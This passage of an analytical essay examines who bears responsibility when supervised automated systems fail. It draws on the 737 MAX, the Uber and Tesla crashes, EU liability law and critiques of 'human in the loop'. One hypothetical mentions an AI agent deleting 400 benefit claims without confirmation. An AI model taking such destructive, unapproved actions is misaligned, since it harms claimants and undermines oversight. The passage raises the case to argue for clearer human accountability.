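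### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The aircraft's safety analysis had relied on pilots to recognise and correct a fault almost immediately.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

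Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To end the cycle, the pilots had to disconnect the electric motor with two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and would follow the memorised procedure. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

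This classification, which was based on confidence in the pilots, removed a reason to make the hardware safer. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the hazard was not rated severe enough to require a backup such as a second sensor.

The NTSB's report does not give the expected response time in seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure puts it at four seconds, based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. A joint review by aviation authorities later found no studies to support the guidance on pilots' reaction times.

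Boeing had evidence that four seconds could be too short. In simulator tests in 2012, one pilot responded in about four seconds with a colleague's help, but another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should design for pilots who failed to recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it.

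The tests were also easier than a real failure. Boeing assessed the hazard by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings, so a real crew would have had several problems to diagnose at once instead of one.

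In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down. It did not shut down in either crash. Those at a meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed. By then Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds but had not updated the certification plans to describe the change. The chief project engineer approved the design without knowing that it relied on one sensor.

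On the day before the first crash, a Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain recorded several alerts in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next crew took off on 29 October 2018 without this information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered it repeatedly, but not fully at the end, and all 189 people on board died.

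In November the FAA ordered that the flight manual be changed to include a description of the symptoms and an instruction to leave the switches in the cutout position. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew met the same kind of fault soon after take-off. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the nose was still tilted down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the electric motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

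The safe landing shows that a crew could recover. Other failures also contributed to the accidents, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The NTSB left the analysis of the accident pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators, but it compared all three flights and found that the crews' responses differed and none matched Boeing's assumptions. An assessment that depends on human performance has to hold for ordinary crews, including those without a third pilot to help.

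The pilots had the authority to override MCAS throughout, but they lacked time and a clear indication of which action to take first. The case is also evidence against treating repeated interaction as a safeguard in itself. The pilots' commands kept changing what MCAS did next, which resembles Chiodo and colleagues' involved interaction. Yet more than 20 exchanges gave the Lion Air crew very little information about the cause, and none included a prompt from MCAS that they could have understood and answered.

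The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also wanted cockpit systems that show crews which action is most urgent. One of its officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that every design needs assumptions but designers have to validate them.

### Where learning systems differ

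A provider that relies on caseworkers to catch a fraud score's errors makes the same kind of assumption as Boeing did. The provider can test this assumption with realistic workloads, missing documents and several problems in one file. But the comparison has limits, because MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn. Investigators could trace its activation to one bad sensor reading, and engineers could reduce the danger by having MCAS use both sensors, as a related system on a US Air Force tanker already did.

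A learned fraud score may have no such faulty part. It can be wrong about a group of claimants because of the thousands of past cases it learned from, and its developers may be unable to list its possible failures before they release it. Tests with caseworkers can also go out of date, because the errors may become rarer or harder to recognise if the provider retrains the model or the people who claim benefits change.

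The pilots knew at once that something was wrong, even if they could not tell what. A caseworker who receives a wrong score usually gets no warning, so better alarms would help her only if the system could detect its own mistakes. But an office, unlike a pilot, can often leave things as they are while someone investigates. If the designer makes continued payment the default, the caseworker has days to act instead of seconds.

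## Who answers when a supervised system fails

After an accident, it is easy to see who was operating the system, but it may take months to find out who chose the sensor, the workload or the default setting. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that blame often ends up with an operator who had little control over what happened. Two fatal car crashes, one in Arizona and one in Florida, show how far this is true and where the law can already hold the companies behind the machine liable.

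### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that folds up in a crash and absorbs the force to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person. This can happen by accident or intentionally.

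Her argument starts from a mismatch between control and responsibility. Autopilots now do most of the flying on many flights, but US rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Certification adds to the mismatch because regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the official account can include only the pilot's malfunction, even if the handover itself was the problem.

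Elish built the concept on two accidents. At Three Mile Island, operators misled by their instruments shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it mainly to human error.

The second accident was the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Lowering the nose would have ended the stall. But when the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, even though that was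 the correct action. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of this type but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

This evidence is mostly about public opinion. Elish writes that she is studying cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and official investigators of both accidents found causes beyond the operators. She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish concludes that a crumple zone is most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the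 design.

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to hold fairly responsible, whereas in a crumple zone somebody is held responsible unfairly or for more than that person's share. Elish suggests that operators "absorb" responsibility when gaps arise. A rule that closes a gap by requiring a caseworker's signature can therefore create a crumple zone if she has no time to check what she signs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, by Chiodo and colleagues, adds a practical objection: a faulty system may stay in use because a person has taken the blame for it.

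### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving software, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline from the car's data:

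| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Radar detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | The car kept its speed |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | The car kept its speed |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | The car kept its speed |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
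| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software registered an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | An alert sounded as the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | No new classification | The operator turned the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as she did, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

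Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could increase. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard even to lessen the impact.

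A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the delay and the limits made each other worse. The car had about 22 metres left when the software registered the emergency. It would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph if only the delay had been removed, and at about 36 mph if only the limits had been removed. With both removed, it could just have stopped in time if the brakes had reached full force instantly, which real brakes do not.

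The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre found a similar benefit when it tested a real car with a dummy.

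The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Uber had trained her for three weeks and banned phones at the wheel. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction.

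Uber, her employer, had made such neglect more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed the hazard or the phone. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, in less than a year its managers had found 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings do not assign fault. The agency investigates accidents to prevent others, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages claims.

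Prosecutors treated Uber and the operator differently. Elish reports that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

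Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and the one-second delay removed. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds. These changes show that better precautions were available, although Uber was now testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

### Key Largo, 2019

The driver in the second crash owned the car. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to supervise it, so the driver is a human on the loop. On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla was travelling at about 62 mph in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

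In *Benavides*, Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, a strategy that had worked before, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party, who had neither chosen Autopilot nor misused it. The judge largely rejected Tesla's argument before the trial and let a jury decide whether the design was defective.

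In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Fintool, a financial information site, reports that the jury assigned the other 67 percent to McGee. The damages against Tesla totaled $243 million. Electrek (2026) lists $43 million in compensatory damages, to make up for the victims' losses, and $200 million in punitive damages, to punish the company. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

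The $43 million appears to be Tesla's one-third share of about $130 million in compensatory damages. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to reduce the compensatory award to no more than $69 million, which would not be a reduction if the whole award had been $43 million. The company also argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that the car was not defective and that it had given extensive warnings. As a fallback, it argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against it, or about $127 million.

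Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. A manufacturers' association supported the company, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Curley reported that Tesla was still urging the appeal court to set the verdict aside (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

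The jury assigned McGee twice as much of the fault as Tesla, which weakens the association's objection. A manufacturer can reasonably say that it cannot prevent every reckless act, but its design or advertising may still have made a particular act more likely.

### Do operators always take the blame?

Human operators do not always take all the blame when a supervised system fails. In *Benavides*, a jury held the manufacturer partly responsible even though the driver was plainly inattentive. The Tempe case is closer to Elish's description of operators absorbing the blame, since the operator was the only person convicted, although investigators had found serious failings at Uber.

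The outcomes differed partly because the Arizona case was criminal and the Florida case was civil. Arizona's prosecutors had to decide whether they could prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier against a person recorded on video than against a company whose failings were spread over many employees. The Florida jury could divide fault by percentage, and the victims had good reason to pursue a company that could pay. Uber also paid a settlement, so even in Tempe the operator did not bear all the consequences. Civil law may therefore make the company pay when an operator has served as a crumple zone, but the operator keeps the criminal record.

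The two cases show that the operator and the company can both be at fault, and that a legal system needs some way to establish the fault of each. They are too few to show how often either outcome occurs.

### When European law reaches the maker

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers without proving carelessness. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products.

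A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use can include a machine operator losing concentration. A manufacturer could therefore struggle to defend a design that is safe only while an operator watches it for hours without a break.

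A manufacturer remains responsible for its product after selling it. Normally it can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a carmaker sends out an update that makes its cars misclassify cyclists, it is liable for resulting injuries much as if it had sold the cars with that defect.

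Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside someone else's software. The directive helps them in several ways:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
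- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. The second presumption could give the AI Act's oversight rules more force. If a provider sells a high-risk system that people cannot oversee effectively, an injured person could argue that the breach of Article 14 is itself a reason to presume a defect. Article 14 does not bind providers yet, and courts have not yet decided whether it counts as a safety requirement of this kind.

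Under the directive, a manufacturer liable to a bystander hit by a supervised car would owe full compensation even if a third party, such as an inattentive driver, also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of it from the driver. Tesla owed the Florida victims only its 33 percent share of the compensation. But the directive provides only for compensation, so it offers no equivalent of the $200 million in punitive damages.

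The directive offers little help to someone who wrongly loses benefits because of a fraud score. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or lost income on its own. A claimant who became ill after losing her payments might have a case, but she would have to link the illness to a defect in the score.

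The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims based on fault, including some that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such claims therefore still depend mainly on national law, which varies between member states, and on whatever records the office and the provider are willing or obliged to release.

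### When an operator deserves blame

Some operators neglect a duty they could have carried out. The Tempe operator was watching a television show when her main task was to watch the road. Describing her only as a crumple zone would imply that she, like a component, could not have acted otherwise.

The NTSB calls prolonged distraction like hers a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Companies therefore have good reason to expect distraction and take precautions. Complacency is a better excuse for an operator whose mind wanders after an hour of uneventful driving than for one who breaks the rules by streaming video for an entire trip.

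A fair assessment should treat the operator and the company separately. The operator should be compared with a competent colleague who has the same information, training, workload and time. If the colleague would probably have failed too, the operator does not deserve the blame. Otherwise, it matters whether the operator knowingly neglected the task or had the sort of lapse that the job tends to cause. The company should be judged on whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented or reduced the harm, given that operators will sometimes fail.

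| Operator | Would a competent colleague probably have prevented the harm? | Did the operator knowingly neglect the task? | Could the maker or employer have reduced the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe operator | Yes, with two to four seconds to respond | Yes | Yes, with a second operator or Volvo's braking |
| Key Largo driver | Yes, by watching the road | Partly, since he looked away for a dropped phone | Yes, according to the jury |
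| Air France pilots | Uncertain, because the warnings were confusing | No | Yes, with newer sensors and clearer warnings |
| Three Mile Island operators | Probably not, with the same instruments | No | Yes, with better instruments and maintenance |
| Therac-25 technicians | No | No | Yes, with correct software |

The answers in the last column do not cancel those in the others, because one party's moral blame does not reduce another's. A jury dividing a sum of money, by contrast, must assign one party a smaller share if it assigns another a larger one. Uber's decision to remove the Tempe operator's colleague does not make her neglect less serious, nor does her rule-breaking make that decision more defensible.

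The test depends on knowing how competent people actually perform in the job. Because almost any error looks avoidable in hindsight, the company should collect this evidence before an accident. A benefits caseworker who has ten files a day and approves a wrongful accusation without reading it has probably neglected her duty. If she has 28.8 seconds per file, the manager who set that pace bears more of the responsibility. And if most of her colleagues miss the same error when the office plants it in their files as a test, the office has no good reason to discipline only the caseworker whose mistake was reported in the newspapers.

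## The argument that the principle separates people from the machines they make

In the Florida case, the driver was the human on the loop, but the jury assigned a third of the fault to the company that designed the car. Anderson and Fort argue that terms like "human on the loop" make designers easy to overlook. They began to question the vocabulary while working on AI ethics with technology developers and industrial partners, who used it rather indiscriminately. They accept "human in the loop" as a technical label in robotics or machine learning but think it is a bad foundation for ethics.

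### The argument in steps

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. The terms offer a person two positions. She is either a component inside the system, like the gunner moving a handle, or an overseer who watches and corrects it from outside.
2. Both positions treat the person and the machine as separate things. A component is useful only until a device can do the same job, and an overseer faces a system that is complete without her.
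3. In fact, the machine consists of earlier human choices and human work, and it needs more of both to keep running.
4. Anyone who asks only whether a human is in the loop will therefore leave out the people who made the machine and maintain it.
5. An ethics of technology should instead begin with how people take part in the communities that produce it.

The person's role as a component also conflicts with her role as an overseer. Anderson and Fort ask why anyone would need an ethics of how she relates to the system if engineers succeed in removing her. This is a fair challenge to oversight that exists only to correct errors, because a better system makes fewer of them. It is weaker where the person has another role, such as giving every claimant a hearing.

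The part of the argument that relies on the origin of the words is weak. People still "dial" a number without thinking of a rotating disc, and a regulator can talk about the loop without thinking of caseworkers as parts of a gun.

The definitions from the Commission's Expert Group are better evidence for the argument. Anderson and Fort read each broader term as adding a power over the system. A human in the loop can steer it, a human on the loop can also watch it, and a human in command can switch it off or decide whether anyone builds it. In each case the person acts on the system from outside. Anderson and Fort remark that being able to get on, get off and steer might have been enough for early humans paddling on a log.

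They also complain that the Expert Group dropped the human component from its definitions without asking whether it is right to treat a person as part of a machine. The question still matters in practice, because a warehouse worker who spends her shift fetching whatever the software tells her to fetch is not overseeing anything.

### Latour's hammer

Anderson and Fort draw on the French sociologist Bruno Latour to show how a machine contains other people's work. Latour traces a hammer, which looks like a simple, finished tool, back to the minerals in its head, the tree that became its handle, the iron smelters and the factories. He calls such objects "folded" because they contain layers of older materials and techniques that the user has no reason to think about. For Latour, the task of ethics is to remember these forgotten intermediaries and to stop treating them as mere means.

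Anderson and Fort extend the idea to people. When engineers treat a worker as a component, they also hide everything about her except the function she performs. The developers of the fraud score in the benefits office, for example, trained it on past claims, so it contains the judgments of the caseworkers who decided them, some of whom may have been hurried or prejudiced. A reviewer who disagrees with the score may be disagreeing with her predecessors, but she sees only a number on her screen.

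It is hard to know where to stop tracing responsibility. Miners dug the copper for the servers that calculate the score, but they had no influence on which claimants it would flag. Assigning responsibility requires separating the contributions that shaped a machine's behaviour from those that only made the machine possible, and the image of the hammer does not help with that. Anderson and Fort let the evaluator decide how widely to define the community, depending on needs and resources. This is practical, but it also lets the evaluator leave people out.

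### A scale of participation

As a remedy, Anderson and Fort propose a scale that rates how much people take part in a technology-producing community. They call it IGP after its categories, which are inclusion, guidance and persistence.

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: how the community views the person | Replaceable by anyone else | Experienced in several activities | Unique, with technology developed around the person's skills and life |
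| Guidance: what influence the person has | Tester, whose use the system merely registers | Trainer, whose suggestions developers implement | Designer of complex parts, together with others |
| Persistence: how long the contribution lasts | Brief, in one phase | Sustained until the community reaches its goals | Evolving, as the work carries over into other communities |

The three levels form a rating from 111 to 333. In a machine-learning project that uses crowdsourced labour, Anderson and Fort rate the people who label data between 111 and 113. The first two digits are low because anyone could do the job and the system only records their answers, but the third can reach 3 because later projects may reuse the dataset. Anderson and Fort rate the project's developers 333.

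Anderson and Fort also apply the scale to self-driving cars. Remote assistants rate 222 or 223, because they build up experience and the car acts directly on their advice. "Sitters", who monitor the car from inside and can do little more than press a red button, rate 112 or 113. A sitter counts as a human in command because she can shut the car down, but Anderson and Fort argue that she is not really in command, since she had no part in developing the car. The Uber operator in Tempe had roughly this job, although she could also steer and brake.

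They do not rate a factory robot, but their categories are easy to apply to one. Take a robot arm that picks metal parts out of a bin and places them on a conveyor:

| Who | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who designed the gripping software | 333 | The maker built the product around her expertise and uses her software in other robots |
| Technician who maintains the arm | 222 | He knows several machines, the maker adopts his fixes, and he stays for the life of the installation |
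| Workers who outlined parts in thousands of photographs | 113 | Anyone could do it and nobody asks for their suggestions, but the images also train later models |
| Line supervisor with a stop button | 112 | The factory could replace her with anyone, and she can only halt the arm, but she is there throughout |

Someone looking for a human in or on the loop would find only the supervisor. The scale also includes the other three and gives the factory ratings it can try to improve. If the factory trained the supervisor on other machines and the maker acted on her reports of jammed parts, her rating would rise from 112 to 222. Anderson and Fort care more about this kind of reflection than about the exact numbers. They also warn that when AI is deeply integrated into a production line, "shut off the AI" does not solve most problems and gives a false sense of security.

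However, a stop button can save someone's arm, yet it scores very low on the scale because the scale measures participation rather than control. The scale also ranks being replaceable at the bottom. That is reasonable as a judgment of how a company values its workers, but being replaceable can be an advantage in safety work. Any trained person should be able to stop the robot, and a robot that only one engineer understands becomes a hazard when that engineer is away.

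A high rating does not mean the project is good either, since a team building something harmful could rate 333 throughout. Anderson and Fort acknowledge in a footnote that the scale does not directly address malevolent communities. They assume that ethical results require participation, and expect the ratings to expose such communities if the evaluation includes the people they harm. But a community with something to hide is unlikely to include those people.

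### The people around a robot

*Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy* (Xu and Hauser, 2024) examines how much apparently autonomous machines depend on people. It describes a year of observation in a university robotics laboratory, with 45 visits of two to five hours each. Xu and Hauser followed two projects, one on a humanoid robot they call Dra and the other on BBot, a chair-shaped robot for moving hospital patients. Sixteen roboticists worked on the two projects.

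In one series of tests, new code was supposed to make Dra pick up a hammer-like object by itself and put it in a box. The code did not keep the robot steady, so a roboticist braced its heels with his feet. Another held it with one hand and kept the other hand on the switch of the tether it hung from. Because Dra had a limited reach, the team marked the floor and the table with bright tape so that the robot and the object were in the same places for every attempt.

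The team also made a video of Dra cooking instant noodles. A roboticist outside the frame controlled the robot through a virtual reality headset. Others had already opened the packet and poured water into the pot, since a spill could have damaged the robot. They had also replaced the foil seasoning sachet, which Dra's grippers could hardly handle, with a plastic bottle. Viewers saw neither the cables nor any tether.

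The roboticists did not lie about this. They identified the video as a teleoperation demonstration in its title and labeled how much they had sped it up. Xu and Hauser interpret the hidden help mainly as care, and compare it to a nurse grooming a patient before the family visits.

They also report that the BBot team hoped to free nurses from pushing wheelchairs but did not directly involve any nurses in the project. This supports the case for looking at who takes part in making a machine. A hospital could put a nurse in charge of BBot's stop button and call her the human in the loop, even though nobody had asked her what patients need while being moved.

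The study is weaker evidence about robots in everyday use because it covers a single academic laboratory, and prototypes need far more help than finished products. A welding robot in a car factory can work a whole shift without anyone steadying it. Also, in the noodle video, asking who was in the loop would have identified the operator with the headset, though not the person who opened the packet.

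In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) similarly argue that the reliability of commercial "autonomous" systems typically rests on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators who keep correcting errors. This adds to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because an operator who may take the blame for a failure may also have prevented many earlier ones for which the system got the credit. Medsker and Virmani rely on earlier research and do not measure how much correction today's systems need.

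Medsker and Virmani also object to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, whereas Kantian philosophers use it for a being that can give itself moral law. When a company blames a failure on the system's autonomous behaviour, it blurs the two senses, and the explanation seems complete without mentioning any person. Medsker and Virmani want incident reports to specify the human decisions behind such behaviour. If an AI agent deleted 400 benefit claims, the report would have to identify who gave it permission to delete records and who decided that nobody needed to confirm the deletions. This would show the makers' role more directly than a participation rating would.

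### Responsibility in a network

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, go further. They doubt that responsibility belongs to single people or organisations at all.

Kropp and Renner's main example, which draws on two research projects, is a boy called Noah whose hand-washing has become compulsive. His family can take part in a study of a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability. When his stress rises, the band gives him a gentle signal so that he can use the techniques he has learned in therapy. Whether this works depends on Noah, his family, his therapists, the people who process the data and the device. Kropp and Renner call this joint capacity to act "co-agency". They write that a robot likewise can act only together with people who deploy and maintain it, and that those people need the robot and its infrastructure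 to do their work.

They borrow a distinction from a later book by Latour, in which an "intermediary" passes something on unchanged and a "mediator" transforms it. A cable that carries Noah's readings is an intermediary, and the algorithm that decides which readings count as stress is a mediator. In these terms, the former caseworkers whose work shaped the fraud score would be mediators, because other caseworkers would have produced a different score.

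If the wristband failed to warn Noah, the cause could be a bad sensor, a threshold based on too little data about children, or a therapist who trusted the device too much. Kropp and Renner conclude that it is ineffective to assign responsibility to separate components or to fix everyone's share in advance. They recognise that each participant may assume someone else is handling the problem. Their seven guidelines are meant to counter this, for example by keeping the design open to revision, validating the calibration continuously, mapping possible side effects and making sure therapists can still judge progress without the sensor data. They do not claim to have settled how to organise responsibility.

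Kropp and Renner's account of how people and devices act together is convincing, but it does not follow that no one in particular is responsible. The company chose the threshold, the clinic decided to try the device on children, and the therapist could compare its data with what she saw in each session. One can ask what each of them knew and could have changed, even if nobody can say how much each contributed to the failure. Kropp and Renner provide a good starting point when they write that certain actors authorise the introduction of AI, and that none of them is an AI.

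### Principles that start with people

In 2010, a group of British researchers from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted five ethical rules for robotics at a retreat held by two UK research councils. The rules appeared online in 2011 and in a journal in 2017 (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, *Principles of robotics*). The group started with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to obey people and not harm them. It rejected these laws, arguing that real ones have to address the humans who design and use robots.

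Under the second rule, humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and under the fifth, it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group suggested a register like the one for cars, or an online licence naming both the robot's designer or manufacturer and the person who acquired it. An injured person could use the register to start finding out who is responsible. If a robot malfunctions because of both a design problem and a user's modifications, the designer and the user might share the fault.

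These rules separate people from machines very sharply. Boden and colleagues call robots tools and products, and add that they are "simply not people". The rules still make designers' responsibility clear, because if a robot cannot be responsible, some human has to be. This counts against the idea that separating people from machines obscures designers' responsibility. A rule is more likely to obscure it if the only person it mentions is the supervisor.

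Anderson and Fort would probably object to the word "tool", because they agree with Latour that even a hammer is not neutral. But a tool can reflect its maker's choices without being responsible for anything.

Boddington's (2016) commentary on the rules, *EPSRC principles of robotics*, suggested that the rules may need to distinguish the ethics of designing robots from the ethics of using them. For example, if the register listed only a keeper, as the car register does, it would lead the injured person only to the robot's owner, so the licence with two names would be better.

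### Does the phrase deny other duties?

A lawyer could reply to Anderson and Fort that "human in the loop" refers to one safeguard, a person's ability to intervene while a system is in use, and does not rule out other duties, just as a rule requiring fire extinguishers does not excuse an architect from providing exits. The EDPS chose to cover only real-time oversight in its paper, which does not imply a view about who is responsible. The AI Act even makes the provider responsible for designing the system so that people can oversee it.

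This reply refutes any claim that the phrase excludes makers by definition. The best answer to it is that a phrase can distract people from makers without excluding them. Medsker and Virmani argue that a mandatory review step often gives an organisation a legal defence and someone to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes start-up developers who dismissed problems as human error. They too had stopped looking at their own part in those problems.

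None of this isolates the effect of the words, though. Arizona's prosecutors would have found it easier to charge the Uber operator than the company, whatever anyone called her. A researcher could test the effect by giving two groups the same accident report, calling the operator "the human in the loop" in one version and "an employee" in the other, and comparing how the groups divide the blame. Anderson and Fort offer history and conceptual analysis but no such test, so their claim about how the vocabulary affects people's attention is plausible but unproven.

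### The design cycle in the official definitions

The official vocabulary takes some account of how systems are made. The Expert Group's definition of a human on the loop includes intervention during the design cycle, as Anderson and Fort record in their own table of meanings. The group also tried out its guidelines with organisations and in July 2020 published a self-assessment checklist, which the European Commission describes as a tool for both developers and deployers.

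One point in defence of Anderson and Fort is that the definition treats design as an occasion for someone to intervene, but doesn't identify that person or mention the designers' own responsibility. An outside adviser who attended two design meetings might satisfy it. Some later definitions, including the one in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, leave out the design stage. Even so, the fault lies mostly with how people use the definitions, and the remedy could be modest. The benefits office could keep the term and also record who chose the training data and who set the score at which a payment stops.

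### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

Makers cannot anticipate everything a machine will do. Boden and colleagues accept that robots may learn and adapt, and that users may make them do things their designers did not foresee. Anderson and Fort cite the philosopher Mihály Héder, who sees a paradox in wanting both to let AI act autonomously and to control consequences that nobody can foresee.

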